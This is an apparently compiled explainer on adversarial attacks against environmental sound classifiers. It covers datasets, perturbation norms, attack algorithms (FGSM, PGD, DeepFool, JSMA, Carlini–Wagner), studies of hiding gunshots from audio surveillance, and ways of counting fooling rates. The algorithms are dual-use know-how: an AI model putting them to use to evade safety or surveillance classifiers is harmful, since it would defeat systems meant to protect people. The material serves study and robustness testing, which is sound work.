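# Adversarial attacks on environmental sound classifiers: targeted and untargeted perturbations and fooling rates

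## What is an environmental sound classifier, and what does it mean to fool one?

An environmental sound classifier is a neural network that takes a recording of everyday, non-speech sound and gives it one label, such as siren, dog bark, gun shot or rain, from a fixed list. *Evaluating CNN with Stacked Feature Representations and Audio Spectrogram Transformer Models* (Binandeh Dehaghani, Pena and Aguiar, 2026) lists smart-city monitoring, fault detection, acoustic surveillance and factory quality control among its uses. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) adds helping self-driving cars notice a horn, sorting large sound libraries and screening videos for harmful content. Classifiers can also assist deaf and hard-of-hearing people, and *I'll Keep an Ear Out* (2026) matches their daily needs to the same kinds of sound class.

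An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a recording, computed to make the classifier mislabel it.

### From a siren to a label

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, a number usually scaled to between −1 and 1. At the common rate of 44,100 samples a second, a five-second recording of a siren is a list of 220,500 numbers. Some classifiers take this list directly as input, but most first convert it into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time.

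The Audio Spectrogram Transformer, which Gong, Chung and Glass (2021) introduced in *AST*, slides a 25-millisecond window along the waveform in 10-millisecond steps and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands at each step. A five-second recording of a siren becomes a grid of 128 by 500 values. The model cuts this grid into 588 overlapping squares of 16 by 16 values and turns each square into a vector of 768 numbers, then adds a second vector that marks the square's place in the grid. Twelve transformer layers mix information between the squares and gather it into one summary vector. A final layer converts that vector into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score, such as "siren", becomes the label.

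Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, write this last rule as k(x) = arg max P(y | x, θ). The label is the class y with the highest probability, given the recording x and the network's weights θ. The size of the lead doesn't matter, so a recording with probabilities of 0.51 for siren and 0.49 for another class gets the same label as one with 0.99 and 0.01. An attacker only has to make some other class the most probable.

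Some classifiers score a clip in short windows. *General-purpose Tagging of Freesound Audio with AudioSet Labels* (Fonseca, Plakal and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple baseline that scores a quarter-second window every eighth of a second and averages the results. The five-second siren gets 39 sets of scores, and the attacker has to shift their average.

### Waveforms and spectrograms

There are several types of spectrogram, and the attack studies use most of them. *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2020) compares three types.

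- The short-time Fourier transform cuts the signal into short overlapping frames and computes the strength of each frequency in each frame.
- Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) take the mel version of that picture, described below, and compress each frame into a handful of numbers (13, 20 or 40 in this study) with a cosine transform.
- The wavelet transform swaps the fixed-length frame for a short wave that it stretches and squeezes, so that it analyses the signal at several scales.

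The mel spectrogram groups the Fourier frequencies into bands that follow human pitch perception, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Taking the logarithm of the energy in each band gives the log-mel spectrogram, the most common input. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) gives the usual reasons for using it, which are its compactness and a frequency resolution suited to human hearing.

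Without an attack, the choice of input affected accuracy only slightly in a fairly direct comparison by Subramanian and colleagues. Four of their five classifiers took log-mel spectrograms as input, and one took the waveform. The waveform classifier had the same basic design as one of the log-mel classifiers. It labelled 86.1% of test clips correctly, compared with 89.9% for the log-mel version.

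An attacker who alters a spectrogram, rather than the recording itself, still needs a recording that produces the altered spectrogram. The usual spectrogram doesn't keep all the information in the original sound.

### The recordings, and the models that lead on them

Four collections of labelled clips carry most of the evidence. All four draw on Freesound, a website where users share recordings.

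| Dataset | Clips | Classes | Clip length |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K | 8,732 | 10 | 0.1 to 4 seconds |
| ESC-50 | 2,000 | 50 | 5 seconds |
| ESC-10 (part of ESC-50) | 400 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| FSDKaggle2018 | 11,073 | 41 | 0.3 to 30 seconds |

UrbanSound8K comes from New York University, according to Soundata, a software library for loading sound datasets. Its ten classes are jackhammers, drills, air conditioners, idling engines, sirens, car horns, gun shots, barking dogs, street music and children playing. The clips keep the format their uploaders chose, and audEERING's *urbansound8k* page lists sampling rates from 8,000 to 192,000 samples per second. One second of sound can therefore contain 24 times as many numbers in one file as in another, until the researcher converts the files to a common rate.

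ESC-50 has 40 clips for each class, and its classes include crying baby, church bells and siren. ESC-10 keeps ten of those classes, including rain, sneezing, chainsaw and rooster, but not siren. FSDKaggle2018 is less strictly environmental because it mixes domestic and animal sounds with musical instruments, and some of the attack evidence from it concerns cellos and snare drums. Its labels are also less reliable. Fonseca and colleagues report that people had checked only 3,710 of the 9,473 training clips by hand, but all 1,600 of the clips that count towards the test score.

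On ESC-50 the best classifiers now make very few mistakes. In *Representation-Regularized Convolutional Audio Transformer for Audio Understanding*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report 98.6% accuracy for their own model, 98.1% for BEATs and 96.8% for PaSST. All three are transformers trained first on AudioSet, a collection of about two million YouTube clips, and then on the smaller ESC-50. Gong and colleagues' AST reached 95.6% with that first stage and 88.7% without it. PaSST and AST no longer hold the top scores, but they belong to the leading family. PaSST is also quick to adapt. Koutini, Schlüter and colleagues (2021), who presented it in *Efficient Training of Audio Transformers with Patchout*, could fit it to ESC-50 in under five minutes on a single graphics card.

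Piczak's *ESC-50*, the dataset's own page, reports 81.3% for human listeners, but higher scores don't necessarily mean that the networks hear better than people. Piczak warns that some of the original recordings had already been through processing that may differ by class, mostly the removal of certain frequencies, and a network could pick up on that instead of on the sound. Much of the early attack research also used older networks borrowed from image recognition, such as AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and Piczak's table lists published versions of those at 68.7% and 73.2%. Results about fooling them may not hold for PaSST.

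Newer systems are not limited to a fixed list of labels. *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (2026) describes models that place sounds and written descriptions in a shared space, so they can match a clip against any labels the user types in. Nearly all the evidence on attacks concerns older classifiers with fixed lists.

### What counts as fooling

In Subramanian and colleagues' formulation, a classifier D takes a recording x, a list of m numbers between −1 and 1, and returns one of k labels, y = D(x). The attacker adds a perturbation r of the same length, so the classifier receives x + r.

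In an untargeted attack any error will do:

D(x + r) ≠ y

In a targeted attack the attacker picks a label t in advance, say "street music" for the siren, and nothing else counts:

D(x + r) = t, where t ≠ y

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the one wrong label the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, of which there are nine when the classifier has ten classes and forty-nine when it has fifty.

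Without a limit on r, the attacker could meet either condition by replacing the siren with a recording of street music, so every attack also keeps r small. Some attacks search for the smallest r that changes the label, which is how Esmaeilpour and colleagues state the problem. Others fix a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, and look for the most effective perturbation within it. The untargeted attack in the bird-sound study uses a budget and looks for the perturbation that maximises the loss, the measure of error that the network was trained to reduce.

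Some papers use y for the label the classifier gave before the attack, and others use it for the true label. Suppose the classifier already mistakes a siren for a car horn, and the perturbation changes the label to "siren". Under the first definition the attack has succeeded, even though the classifier is now right. The second definition is more sensible, because it counts an untargeted attack as successful only when the classifier gives a wrong label. The two definitions agree for clips that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

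### Three ways to measure a small change

Researchers measure the size of r with a norm, a rule that reduces a list of numbers to a single number. Three norms are common.

- The ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change.

A perturbation's size can be measured by the number of samples changed, its Euclidean length or the largest change to any sample, and these norms can rank perturbations very differently. Shifting each of the 220,500 samples in a five-second siren clip up or down at random by 0.001 adds a faint hiss, and the perturbation's Euclidean length is about 0.47. Moving only one sample by 0.47 gives the same Euclidean length, but the largest change is 470 times bigger and the listener hears a click. An attacker with a limit on the number of samples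 changed would choose the click, while one with a limit on the largest change would spread the perturbation thinly over the whole clip. Different attack algorithms use different norms, so a paper's choice of algorithm often determines what "small" means in it.

Audio papers also report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which measures in decibels how loud the recording is relative to the perturbation. For a given clip, the SNR gives the same information as the perturbation's Euclidean length. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. At 40 decibels, the perturbation's Euclidean length is a hundredth of the recording's.

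These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker changed. A maximum change of 0.3 would be very large on a waveform that runs from −1 to 1, but on a log-mel spectrogram its significance depends on how the researcher scaled the values.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can use them to compute its gradients, which measure how each score would change if an input value changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs, or nothing at all. An attacker who sees nothing can still build a surrogate model and design a perturbation to fool it, in the hope that the same perturbation will fool the real classifier.

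The line between white-box and black-box attacks varies from paper to paper. Subramanian and colleagues sort attackers into those with perfect, limited and zero knowledge. Their "limited" attacker knows the network's architecture as well as its outputs, which is more than a black-box attacker usually knows. Others call such cases grey-box. White-box tests are the hardest on the classifier and probably the least like a real attack, though if the deployed classifier is a published model such as PaSST, attackers can already get its weights.

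### From images to sirens

This line of research began with images, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible change could make an image classifier err, and that the same change could also mislead a network trained on different data. *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) applied the idea to music genre classification, which raised the problem of turning an altered spectrum back into valid audio. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reported targeted attacks on the speech-to-text network DeepSpeech. The best earlier method could reach only phrases that sounded similar to the original.

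Several studies of adversarial attacks on environmental sound classifiers appeared in 2019, though speech still gets most of the attention. *SirenAttack* (2019), which appeared in January, included sound events among four kinds of audio task. Studies by Subramanian and colleagues and by Abdoli and colleagues followed in August. Later that year, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019) published *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, which tests several classifiers on UrbanSound8K and both ESC sets.

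### What an error could cost

Subramanian and colleagues point out that a surveillance system must not label an explosion as something harmless, and a self-driving car must not ignore a horn. Ntalampiras (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems*, tested a surveillance classifier with three classes: gunshot, car crash, and a background of traffic, rain, wind and crowds. Without an attack, it was right 99.1% of the time. Ntalampiras then used four attack algorithms to make background sounds register as emergencies (false alarms) and emergencies register as background (hidden events).

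False alarms were easy to cause. The best algorithm succeeded almost every time at the lowest strength tested. Hiding a gunshot or a crash was much harder. The best success rate was about 15%, and reaching it took ten times that strength. Ntalampiras suggests that loud, clipped sounds are inherently hard to smooth over. If this difference holds up elsewhere, it is mildly good news, since a burglar or a gunman would presumably want to hide sounds rather than cause false alarms.

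The experiment has weaknesses. Ntalampiras describes an attacker who knows nothing about the model, but the simplest of the four attacks needs a gradient from some network, and the description of the experiments mentions no surrogate. It is safer to treat the figures as white-box results. The sounds came from film sound-effects libraries, and the attacks altered log-mel spectrograms digitally, without any test using sound played to a microphone outdoors.

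Abdoli and colleagues note that most studies let the attacker alter the classifier's input directly, with no room echo or background noise in between. *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* (2025) criticizes earlier attacks on sound classifiers on related grounds: in real surveillance audio, several sounds overlap, and the attacker has to change one without disturbing the rest.

Many uses of sound classifiers have no obvious attacker. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this for most applications outside security in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*. They attack PaSST with perturbations that boost or cut whole frequency bands, roughly as a different microphone or room would, so a wrong label points to a failure that could happen without an attacker.

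## How does an attacker find a small change that alters the label?

A white-box attacker computes, for each number in the input, whether raising or lowering it would push the classifier toward a wrong label. The attacker then changes thousands of these numbers slightly, each in the direction that does so. Each change has almost no effect alone, but the effects add up, as a classifier simple enough to work through by hand shows.

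### One second of sound and a linear score

Suppose a classifier separates "siren" from "not siren" with a single score. It multiplies each sample by a weight and adds up the products:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The classifier labels a sound "siren" when the score is positive. One second of audio at 16,000 samples per second has n = 16,000 samples. In this example, the weights are a mix of 0.01 and −0.01, and the attacker can change each sample by at most 0.01.

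To raise the score, the attacker moves each sample up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. Each move adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so 16,000 samples add 1.6. Reversing all the moves lowers the score by 1.6, so a siren that scored 0.8 drops to −0.8 and is no longer labeled a siren.

If a coin flip decides each direction instead, each sample still contributes 0.0001, but about half the contributions are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of the total (its standard deviation) is 0.0001 × √16,000, or about 0.013, which is about 126 times smaller than 1.6. The two perturbations differ only in their pattern of signs. Both change the same number of samples by the same amount, so they have the same ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

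*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who changes each of the n samples by up to ε can move the score by εmn. This shift grows with the length of the input, even though no sample changes by more than ε. The advantage over noise is at most √n, reached only when all the weights are equally large. If a classifier gave equal weight to 100 samples and ignored the rest, the advantage would be 10.

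Sound classifiers are vulnerable to small changes because their inputs are long. For the five-second clip of 220,500 samples, the same weights would give a shift of about 22 and an advantage over noise of about 470. The shift would be that large only if the weights stayed the same size as clips got longer. A classifier that averages over time would have smaller weights, which would reduce the shift but not the advantage over noise.

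A classifier's ability to withstand random noise is weak evidence that it will withstand an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image network on inputs with random changes of ±ε to each pixel, and it still mislabelled 86.2% of their adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

### Where the linear picture stops

For a linear classifier, the sign rule is exactly optimal under an ℓ∞ budget. In a deep network, the gradient of the score with respect to the input samples acts as the weights, but only near one particular recording, and it changes as the recording changes. If the classifier first computes a spectrogram, that step squares values and takes logarithms, which adds nonlinearity before the network.

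Researchers disagree about how much the bending matters. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are nearly linear because engineers choose components that behave linearly to make training easier. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found some support for this. For 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, they followed the straight path from the original image to its adversarial version. The target class's score rose almost linearly along the path, with a correlation above 0.9.

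However, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) concluded in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at edges, and their method finds every edge that a straight path crosses. The clean input and its attacked version lay in different pieces, and the path between them was less linear than paths in random directions. Both findings can be true, since a path can cross many edges and still climb fairly steadily. But an attacker who computes the gradient only once, at the clean input, relies on a linear piece that the attack soon leaves.

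Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that successful perturbations align less with the original gradient as the perturbation budget increases, and that some even point partly against it.

Sound classifiers show the same limit. Subramanian and colleagues attacked their five classifiers with white noise and with the one-step sign rule, using 246 clips and nearly the same SNR for both, about 20 decibels. Noise changed the label on 21% of attacked clips and the sign rule on 31%, which is far less than a hundredfold advantage.

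### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an algorithm, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs a loss J, usually the cross-entropy J(x, y) = −log P(y | x), which is large when the classifier gives the correct label y a low probability. Near the recording x, the loss is approximately

J(x + r, y) ≈ J(x, y) + r · ∇J(x, y)

where ∇J lists how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. If no value may move by more than ε, the best choice is to move every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

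x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The attacker feeds the recording to the classifier, computes the loss and runs one backward pass to get the gradient. The attacker then multiplies the gradient's signs by ε, adds the result to the recording and clips the samples to between −1 and 1. For an attack on the waveform, the backward pass must also go through the spectrogram step. To limit the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, the attacker keeps the gradient's proportions and adds ε · ∇J / ‖∇J‖₂.

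The targeted version puts the chosen label t into the loss and walks downhill:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, t))

The label and the sign both have to be right, and papers on sound are sometimes unclear about them. Esmaeilpour and colleagues describe FGSM as a targeted attack, but the formula they print is the untargeted form, with the plus sign and the original label.

FGSM takes little computation but is crude. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* on 50,000 ImageNet pictures with pixel values from 0 to 255. Even the smallest values of ε halved the classifier's accuracy. Raising ε to 32 hardly lowered it further, and beyond that accuracy fell slowly towards zero as the perturbation ruined the picture for human viewers too. A longer step mostly adds noise because FGSM computes its direction only once, at the original input.

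### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

The obvious repair is to take a short step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues call this the basic iterative method (BIM):

x₀ = x
xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip moves any value more than ε from the original back to the ε limit. If the gradient for a sample changes sign partway through, BIM can move that sample back, which FGSM can't do because it takes only one step.

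Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one level per step and took 20 steps for a budget of 16 levels. Their targeted version computes the loss for the target class t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. They chose the class that the network considered least likely as the target, to avoid uninteresting errors such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. This version made the network misclassify most of the images it had labelled correctly, even at fairly small budgets.

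Research on environmental sounds uses two variants of BIM. BIM-a stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label, while BIM-b runs for a set number of steps, which takes more computation and usually pushes the recording further into the wrong class.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update but starts from a random point inside the budget:

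x₀ = x + random perturbation within the budget
xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. If the budget limits the largest change, projection clips each value, as in BIM. If the budget limits Euclidean length, projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε. Because the starting point is random, the attacker can restart the search several times and keep the best result.

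Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD searches by starting it from 100,000 random points around individual images from two datasets of small images. The runs ended at clearly different points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. This is decent evidence for small images but weaker evidence for sound classifiers, whose inputs are much longer.

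PGD is still routinely used. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* uses it to measure robustness, including against targeted attacks on a sound's label and on the network's internal representation of the sound.

Under some settings, iterating raises the fooling rate only slightly. In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) attacked a convolutional network that labels 86.2% of its UrbanSound8K test clips correctly. With ε = 0.01, FGSM fooled the network on 44.9% of attacked recordings, and ten steps of PGD fooled it on 50.1%. The targeted success rate rose more, from 12.2% to 30.2%.

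The PGD step size in that experiment was also 0.01, equal to the whole budget. If the search starts from the clean clip, each sample can change only by −0.01, 0 or 0.01, except where values are clipped to the waveform's range. Smaller steps would probably have raised the rate, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

### DeepFool: step to the nearest boundary

The sign methods spend a budget that the attacker has fixed in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, asked instead for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. For a linear score there is an exact answer, a straight line to the boundary where the score is zero:

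r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the worked example, ‖w‖₂² is 16,000 × 0.0001 = 1.6. The siren scored 0.8, so r = −0.5w is enough, and it moves each sample by 0.005, half of the 0.01 budget.

For a deep network with several classes, DeepFool treats the network as linear, moves to where the boundary would be, and looks again:

1. For every other class k, compute how far its score f_k trails the current label's score, and the difference between the two scores' gradients.
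2. Divide the gap by the length of that gradient difference, which estimates the distance to the boundary with class k.
3. Move to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise repeat from the new point.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, so that it ends just across the boundary rather than on it.

Each round needs a gradient for every class, 10 for UrbanSound8K and 50 for ESC-50. The method is untargeted because it picks whichever wrong class is nearest. Restricting the search to one class k makes it targeted. Esmaeilpour and colleagues used a targeted version and averaged over the labels.

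On ImageNet networks, DeepFool's perturbations were less than a tenth as long as those FGSM needed to mislead the network on 90% of images. Part of that gap arises because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured Euclidean length, which DeepFool minimises and FGSM does not. They acknowledge that DeepFool is a greedy algorithm and may miss the shortest perturbation.

DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so the classifier has little confidence in the new label. In Subramanian and colleagues' experiment, the new label had an average probability of 0.35 after the attack, and the original label still had 0.25. "Tearing" was the most common new label, whatever the original sound, so the nearest boundary seems to have depended little on how similar the sounds were.

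### The saliency-map attack: change few values

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, minimised the number of values changed. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is targeted.

1. Compute the Jacobian, the table of derivatives ∂F_j/∂x_i that gives the effect of each input value i on the output for each class j.
2. Score every input value. If raising it would lower the target's output, or raise the combined output of the other classes, its score is 0. Otherwise the score is

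   S(i) = (∂F_t/∂x_i) × |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|

3. Change the value with the highest score by a fixed amount θ.
4. Repeat until the classifier outputs t or the number of changed values reaches a cap.

Few single values satisfy both conditions in step 2, so in practice the attack scores pairs of values. One value might raise the target by 5 but also raise the other classes by 0.1, while another lowers the target by 0.5 and the others by 6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9.

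On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, JSMA reached the chosen label 97.1% of the time and changed 4% of the pixels on average. Larger inputs need much more computation because JSMA ranks every pair of values again at each step. The 128-by-500 spectrogram of a five-second clip has 64,000 values and therefore about two billion pairs. Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet pictures for this reason. The individual changes are also large. In the digit tests, a pixel jumped across its whole range, and changes like that would produce clicks in a waveform.

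### Carlini–Wagner: trade size against success

Szegedy and colleagues' original attack minimised a sum of two terms, the size of the perturbation and the cross-entropy loss for the target label, with an optimiser called L-BFGS. Carlini and Wagner kept the idea and rebuilt the parts. Their Euclidean version solves

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c · g(x + r)

where g measures how far the attack is from succeeding and c sets the exchange rate between the two goals.

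For g they tried seven functions and settled on a margin loss. It uses the logits Z, the raw class scores that the network produces just before it converts them into probabilities:

g(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

Say the siren's logit is 8 and the logit for the target, street music, is 5. Then g is 3, and the optimiser reduces it by closing the gap. With the confidence parameter κ at 0, g stops driving the optimisation once the two logits are equal. With κ at 5, the optimiser continues until street music leads by 5, which takes a larger perturbation and gives a more confident error. The best and worst of the seven functions differed by a factor of about three in the size of perturbation needed, and cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, was the worst.

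The tanh change of variable keeps the result valid. Pixels must stay between 0 and 1, and clipping them after each step can confuse optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner therefore write

x + r = ½(tanh(v) + 1)

and search over v, which can take any value, while the right-hand side always stays between 0 and 1. For a waveform between −1 and 1, x + r = tanh(v) does the same job.

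The attacker still has to choose c. If c is too small, the optimiser shrinks the perturbation without ever changing the label, and if it is too large, the attack works but the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds, and in their tests of the loss functions they ran 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. Studies of sound classifiers have used fewer steps. Bhattacharya and colleagues fixed c at 1 and took 50 steps, while Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, tried c at 1, 3, 5 and 7 with between 25 and 1,500 steps. Because neither study tried c below 1, their perturbations may well be larger than necessary.

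Carlini and Wagner's attack is targeted, but an untargeted version only needs the margin turned round, as Esmaeilpour and colleagues write it. The two main losses then line up like this, with the maximum over i taken across all classes except the one named:

| Loss | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | raise J(x + r, y) | lower J(x + r, t) |
| Margin | lower max(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i, −κ) | lower max(max_{i≠t} Z_i − Z_t, −κ) |

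In Subramanian and colleagues' untargeted tests, the Carlini–Wagner attack left the new label with an average probability of 0.71 and the original with 0.02, a much wider gap than DeepFool produced. Two of the five networks average the outputs of eight separate branches and have no single set of logits, so the attack had to use probabilities there. Carlini and Wagner had found that a margin computed on probabilities often fails. The attack's lowest success rate was on one of those two networks, but it was still 98%, so using probabilities evidently weakened the attack only slightly.

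### Two families

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) treats all these algorithms as combinations of the same parts: the Jacobian, a loss, sometimes a saliency map, and a norm. The sharper division is between attacks that work within a set limit on the size of the change and attacks that seek the smallest change that alters the label. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, call these fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks.

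| Attack | Family | Measure of size | Goal in its original form |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Fixed budget | ℓ∞ | Untargeted |
| BIM | Fixed budget | ℓ∞ | Both |
| PGD | Fixed budget | ℓ∞ | Untargeted |
| L-BFGS | Smallest change | ℓ2 | Targeted |
| DeepFool | Smallest change | ℓ2 | Untargeted |
| JSMA | Smallest change, with a cap | ℓ0 | Targeted |
| Carlini–Wagner | Smallest change | ℓ2, with ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions | Targeted |

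The families of attack produce different measurements. PGD with ε = 0.01 gives the percentage of recordings on which it succeeded within that budget. DeepFool gives a distance for each recording, so a reader with the full list can count how many fall below any limit. A 100% success rate for a smallest-change attack means little without those distances. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful no matter how large a change it needed.

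In Bhattacharya and colleagues' comparison, the Carlini–Wagner attack had a fooling rate of 94.7% and a targeted success rate of 92.2% on the same UrbanSound8K classifier where PGD reached 50.1%. But PGD had to stay within 0.01 per sample, and the paper states no such cap for Carlini–Wagner. Some of the gap may come from a better search and some from louder perturbations, and the percentages don't show how much each contributes.

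Their own attack, which belongs to neither family, trains a second network, the generator, against the classifier in advance. The generator alters the compressed code that an audio codec makes of the recording, and the codec then decodes the altered code into sound. The training loss combines cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, and a penalty on the change to the code. Once trained, the generator needs no search. It produced a perturbed clip in about 4 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for Carlini–Wagner, and had a fooling rate of 99.1%. The size limit applies to the code, though, so it doesn't translate into a maximum change per sample.

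### Why a success rate is only a lower bound

Each attack described here searches for a perturbation that changes the label, but none is guaranteed to find one. A successful search proves that the recording is vulnerable, but after a failed search, a working perturbation may still exist within the size budget. Let V(ε) be the share of recordings for which some perturbation of size ε or less would change the label. An attack can succeed only on these recordings and may miss many of them, so its success rate at ε is at most V(ε) and may be far lower. The robust accuracy measured in a test is therefore an upper bound on the classifier's true robust accuracy.

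In Subramanian and colleagues' results, FGSM failed on many clips whose labels a much quieter perturbation could change. At 20 decibels, it changed the label on 31% of attacked clips. DeepFool changed the label on practically all of them at an average of 42 decibels, and Carlini–Wagner on 99.5% at 46 decibels. A perturbation at 42 decibels has less than a tenth of the Euclidean length of one at 20, so it fits easily within the louder budget. Those averages may be too low, because the DeepFool figure equals the one for the waveform classifier alone, and the five classifiers' separate figures average about 50 decibels.

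Defensive distillation, a defence for image networks, is the best-known case in which attacks failed to find small label-changing perturbations that existed. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division afterwards. Existing attacks had succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks but only 0.5% of the time on distilled ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack then succeeded against distilled networks on every image they tried.

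Their explanation is almost embarrassing. The network had learned to compensate for the division with logits roughly 100 times larger. Without the division, the probabilities were so close to 1 and 0 that the gradient of the loss rounded to exactly zero in the computer's arithmetic. Several attacks were left with no direction to move in, although adversarial examples lay nearly as close as before. The margin loss on the logits avoids the rounding. (FGSM kept failing even after Carlini and Wagner corrected for it, and they could not say why.)

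Alfonso Sallo and colleagues increased the perturbation limits and the number of steps until each attack on their sound classifiers passed a success threshold of 0.9. This avoids false reassurance from attacks that fail only because their budget is too small, but it makes a high success rate a condition of the experiment. The informative result is therefore the budget needed to fool each classifier.

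The software used to run an attack can also lower its fooling rate. Cinà and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests 102 attacks against nine image networks and scores each attack by how close it comes, across all budgets, to the best result any attack achieved. On the same image dataset, APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They trace such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. *AttackBench* (2024), the original paper on the benchmark, also reports library errors that stop some attacks from running properly.

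The benchmark covers only image classifiers, so it doesn't show how well an attack works on sound. A tester can still run several attacks with restarts, keep the best perturbation from each run rather than the last, and count a recording as vulnerable if any attack succeeds. This gives a tighter lower bound on vulnerability. An upper bound requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget works. Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that such proofs were much harder to produce and that every attempt until then had relied on approximations.

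## How is a fooling rate measured, and when can two rates be compared?

Two groups could run the same attack on the same clips, get identical labels from the classifier, and still report fooling rates several percentage points apart because they count successes differently. The gap can reach 30 points when the attack is weak and the classifier is mediocre.

### Five ways to count

Write k(x) for the label the classifier gives a clip x, y for the true label, r for the perturbation and t for the attacker's target. N is the number of clips in the test, and # stands for "the number of clips for which". These are the measures in use:

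- Label-change rate = #[k(x + r) ≠ k(x)] / N
- Error rate under attack = #[k(x + r) ≠ y] / N
- Fooling rate on correct clips = #[k(x) = y and k(x + r) ≠ y] / #[k(x) = y]
- Targeted success rate = #[k(x + r) = t] / N
- Robust accuracy = #[k(x + r) = y] / N

Papers use "fooling rate" or "attack success rate" for any of the first three. An early source for the label-change rate is the image-research paper *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which called it the fooling ratio and measured it on 50,000 pictures. It needs no true labels, so researchers can compute it on unannotated recordings. Abdoli and colleagues adopted it for sound. They describe an untargeted attack as one that makes the classifier depart from the true class, but their formula compares the new label with the classifier's own earlier label.

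Suppose a classifier labels 880 of 1,000 clips correctly before an attack and 264 afterwards. Of the 120 clips it mislabelled before the attack, 90 get a different wrong label afterwards.

| Before the attack | After the attack | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 264 |
| Right | Wrong | 616 |
| Wrong | Same wrong label | 30 |
| Wrong | Another wrong label | 90 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 |

The attack changed the label on 616 + 90 = 706 clips, a rate of 70.6%. After the attack, the label is wrong on 736 clips, or 73.6%, so robust accuracy is 26.4%. Of the 880 clips classified correctly before the attack, 616 changed label, or 70.0%.

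The three fooling rates are close here because the classifier is good and the attack is strong. If an attack had no effect, the label-change rate and the rate on correct clips would both be zero, but the error rate under attack would equal the share of clips the classifier already got wrong. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues trained networks on ESC-50 that were right on 64% to 72% of test clips, so counting errors over all clips would give an attack with no effect a fooling rate of 28% to 36%.

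### Converting one rate into another

Call the accuracy before the attack a and the fooling rate on correct clips F. If no wrong clip becomes right, then

robust accuracy = a(1 − F)

error rate under attack = 1 − a(1 − F)

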